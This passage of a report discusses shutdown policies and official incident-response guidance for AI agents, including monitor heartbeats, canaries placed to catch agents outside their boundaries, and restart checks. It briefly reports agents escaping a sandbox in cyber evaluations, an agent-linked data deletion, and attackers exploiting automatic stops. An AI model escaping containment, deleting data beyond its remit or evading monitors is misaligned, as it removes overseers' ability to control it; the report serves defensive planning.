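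Automatic stops also give outsiders a way to interrupt a company's work. An attacker who knows that an unanswered alarm stops the agents could set one off by using a decoy, while flooding the on-call phone with calls so that nobody answers. Stopping the invoice agent would make its list late, but the agent defending the network might stop at the moment the attacker chose.

### What official guidance asks for

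NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the October document that defines a "control incident", gives the most direct official advice on stopping agents. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the title's wording to an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications.

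The agencies ask developers to decide in advance how to respond to defined scenarios and to build infrastructure that enforces those responses automatically. Developers should also be able to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate" an agent's activity, though the agencies don't specify a time limit. This applies to near-misses as well as incidents, so an agent's failed attempt to leave its sandbox could justify stopping it. The practices also include drills, and a severity scale that would help staff decide which alerts justify paging someone at night.

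The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that developers should define each agent's boundaries, place decoys called canaries where only an agent outside those boundaries would find them, and test their monitors by attacking them. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the agencies recommend monitoring the model, its software, the host machine and the network, but omit identity, meaning the accounts and credentials an agent uses. He co-founded a security company and has an interest in the subject, but the objection is reasonable. At PocketOS, unusual use of a valid token was one of the few signs before the deletion.

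The practice closest to an alarm triggered by silence is a call, in The Vanguard USA's summary, for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering. To follow this advice, a developer needs something like a heartbeat from each monitor, and should stop the agents a monitor was watching if it goes silent. Neither the practices on preparation nor The Vanguard USA's summary of the rest mentions scheduled reports from the agents themselves.

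That is a reasonable priority for training and evaluation, where a crashed agent usually wastes only computing time. It is less suitable for a company that depends on an agent's nightly work. The invoice company would also want to know that its agent had stopped at 02:10, even if every monitor was working.

Before a restart, developers should check that monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms work. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* adds that work should resume only when the organisation's leadership is satisfied with the risk. Eurasia Review argues for a stricter test, in which the repaired controls must withstand a challenge comparable to the one that defeated them. When OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations in July, the repaired flaw would have passed a check, but agents soon got out through another flaw. Testing the whole package server might have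 exposed this second flaw, but nobody knew about it, so testers would have had to discover it.

In May, CISA (2026), the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* for organisations that use agents. TinyFish, a company blog, quotes its advice to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Edwards (2026), in *US, Allies Issue Joint Guidance on Agentic AI System Security*, lists gradual deployment, rigorous monitoring and human oversight among the guidance's recommendations. Her outline doesn't mention scheduled reports or an alarm that goes off when a report doesn't arrive, though an outline could leave out such a detail.

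According to Doolpa's *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security* (2026), the agencies also want human approval for irreversible operations such as deleting data or moving money. If nobody answers the approval request, the agent does not proceed, so the company needs a timer only for actions that the agent can take without asking.
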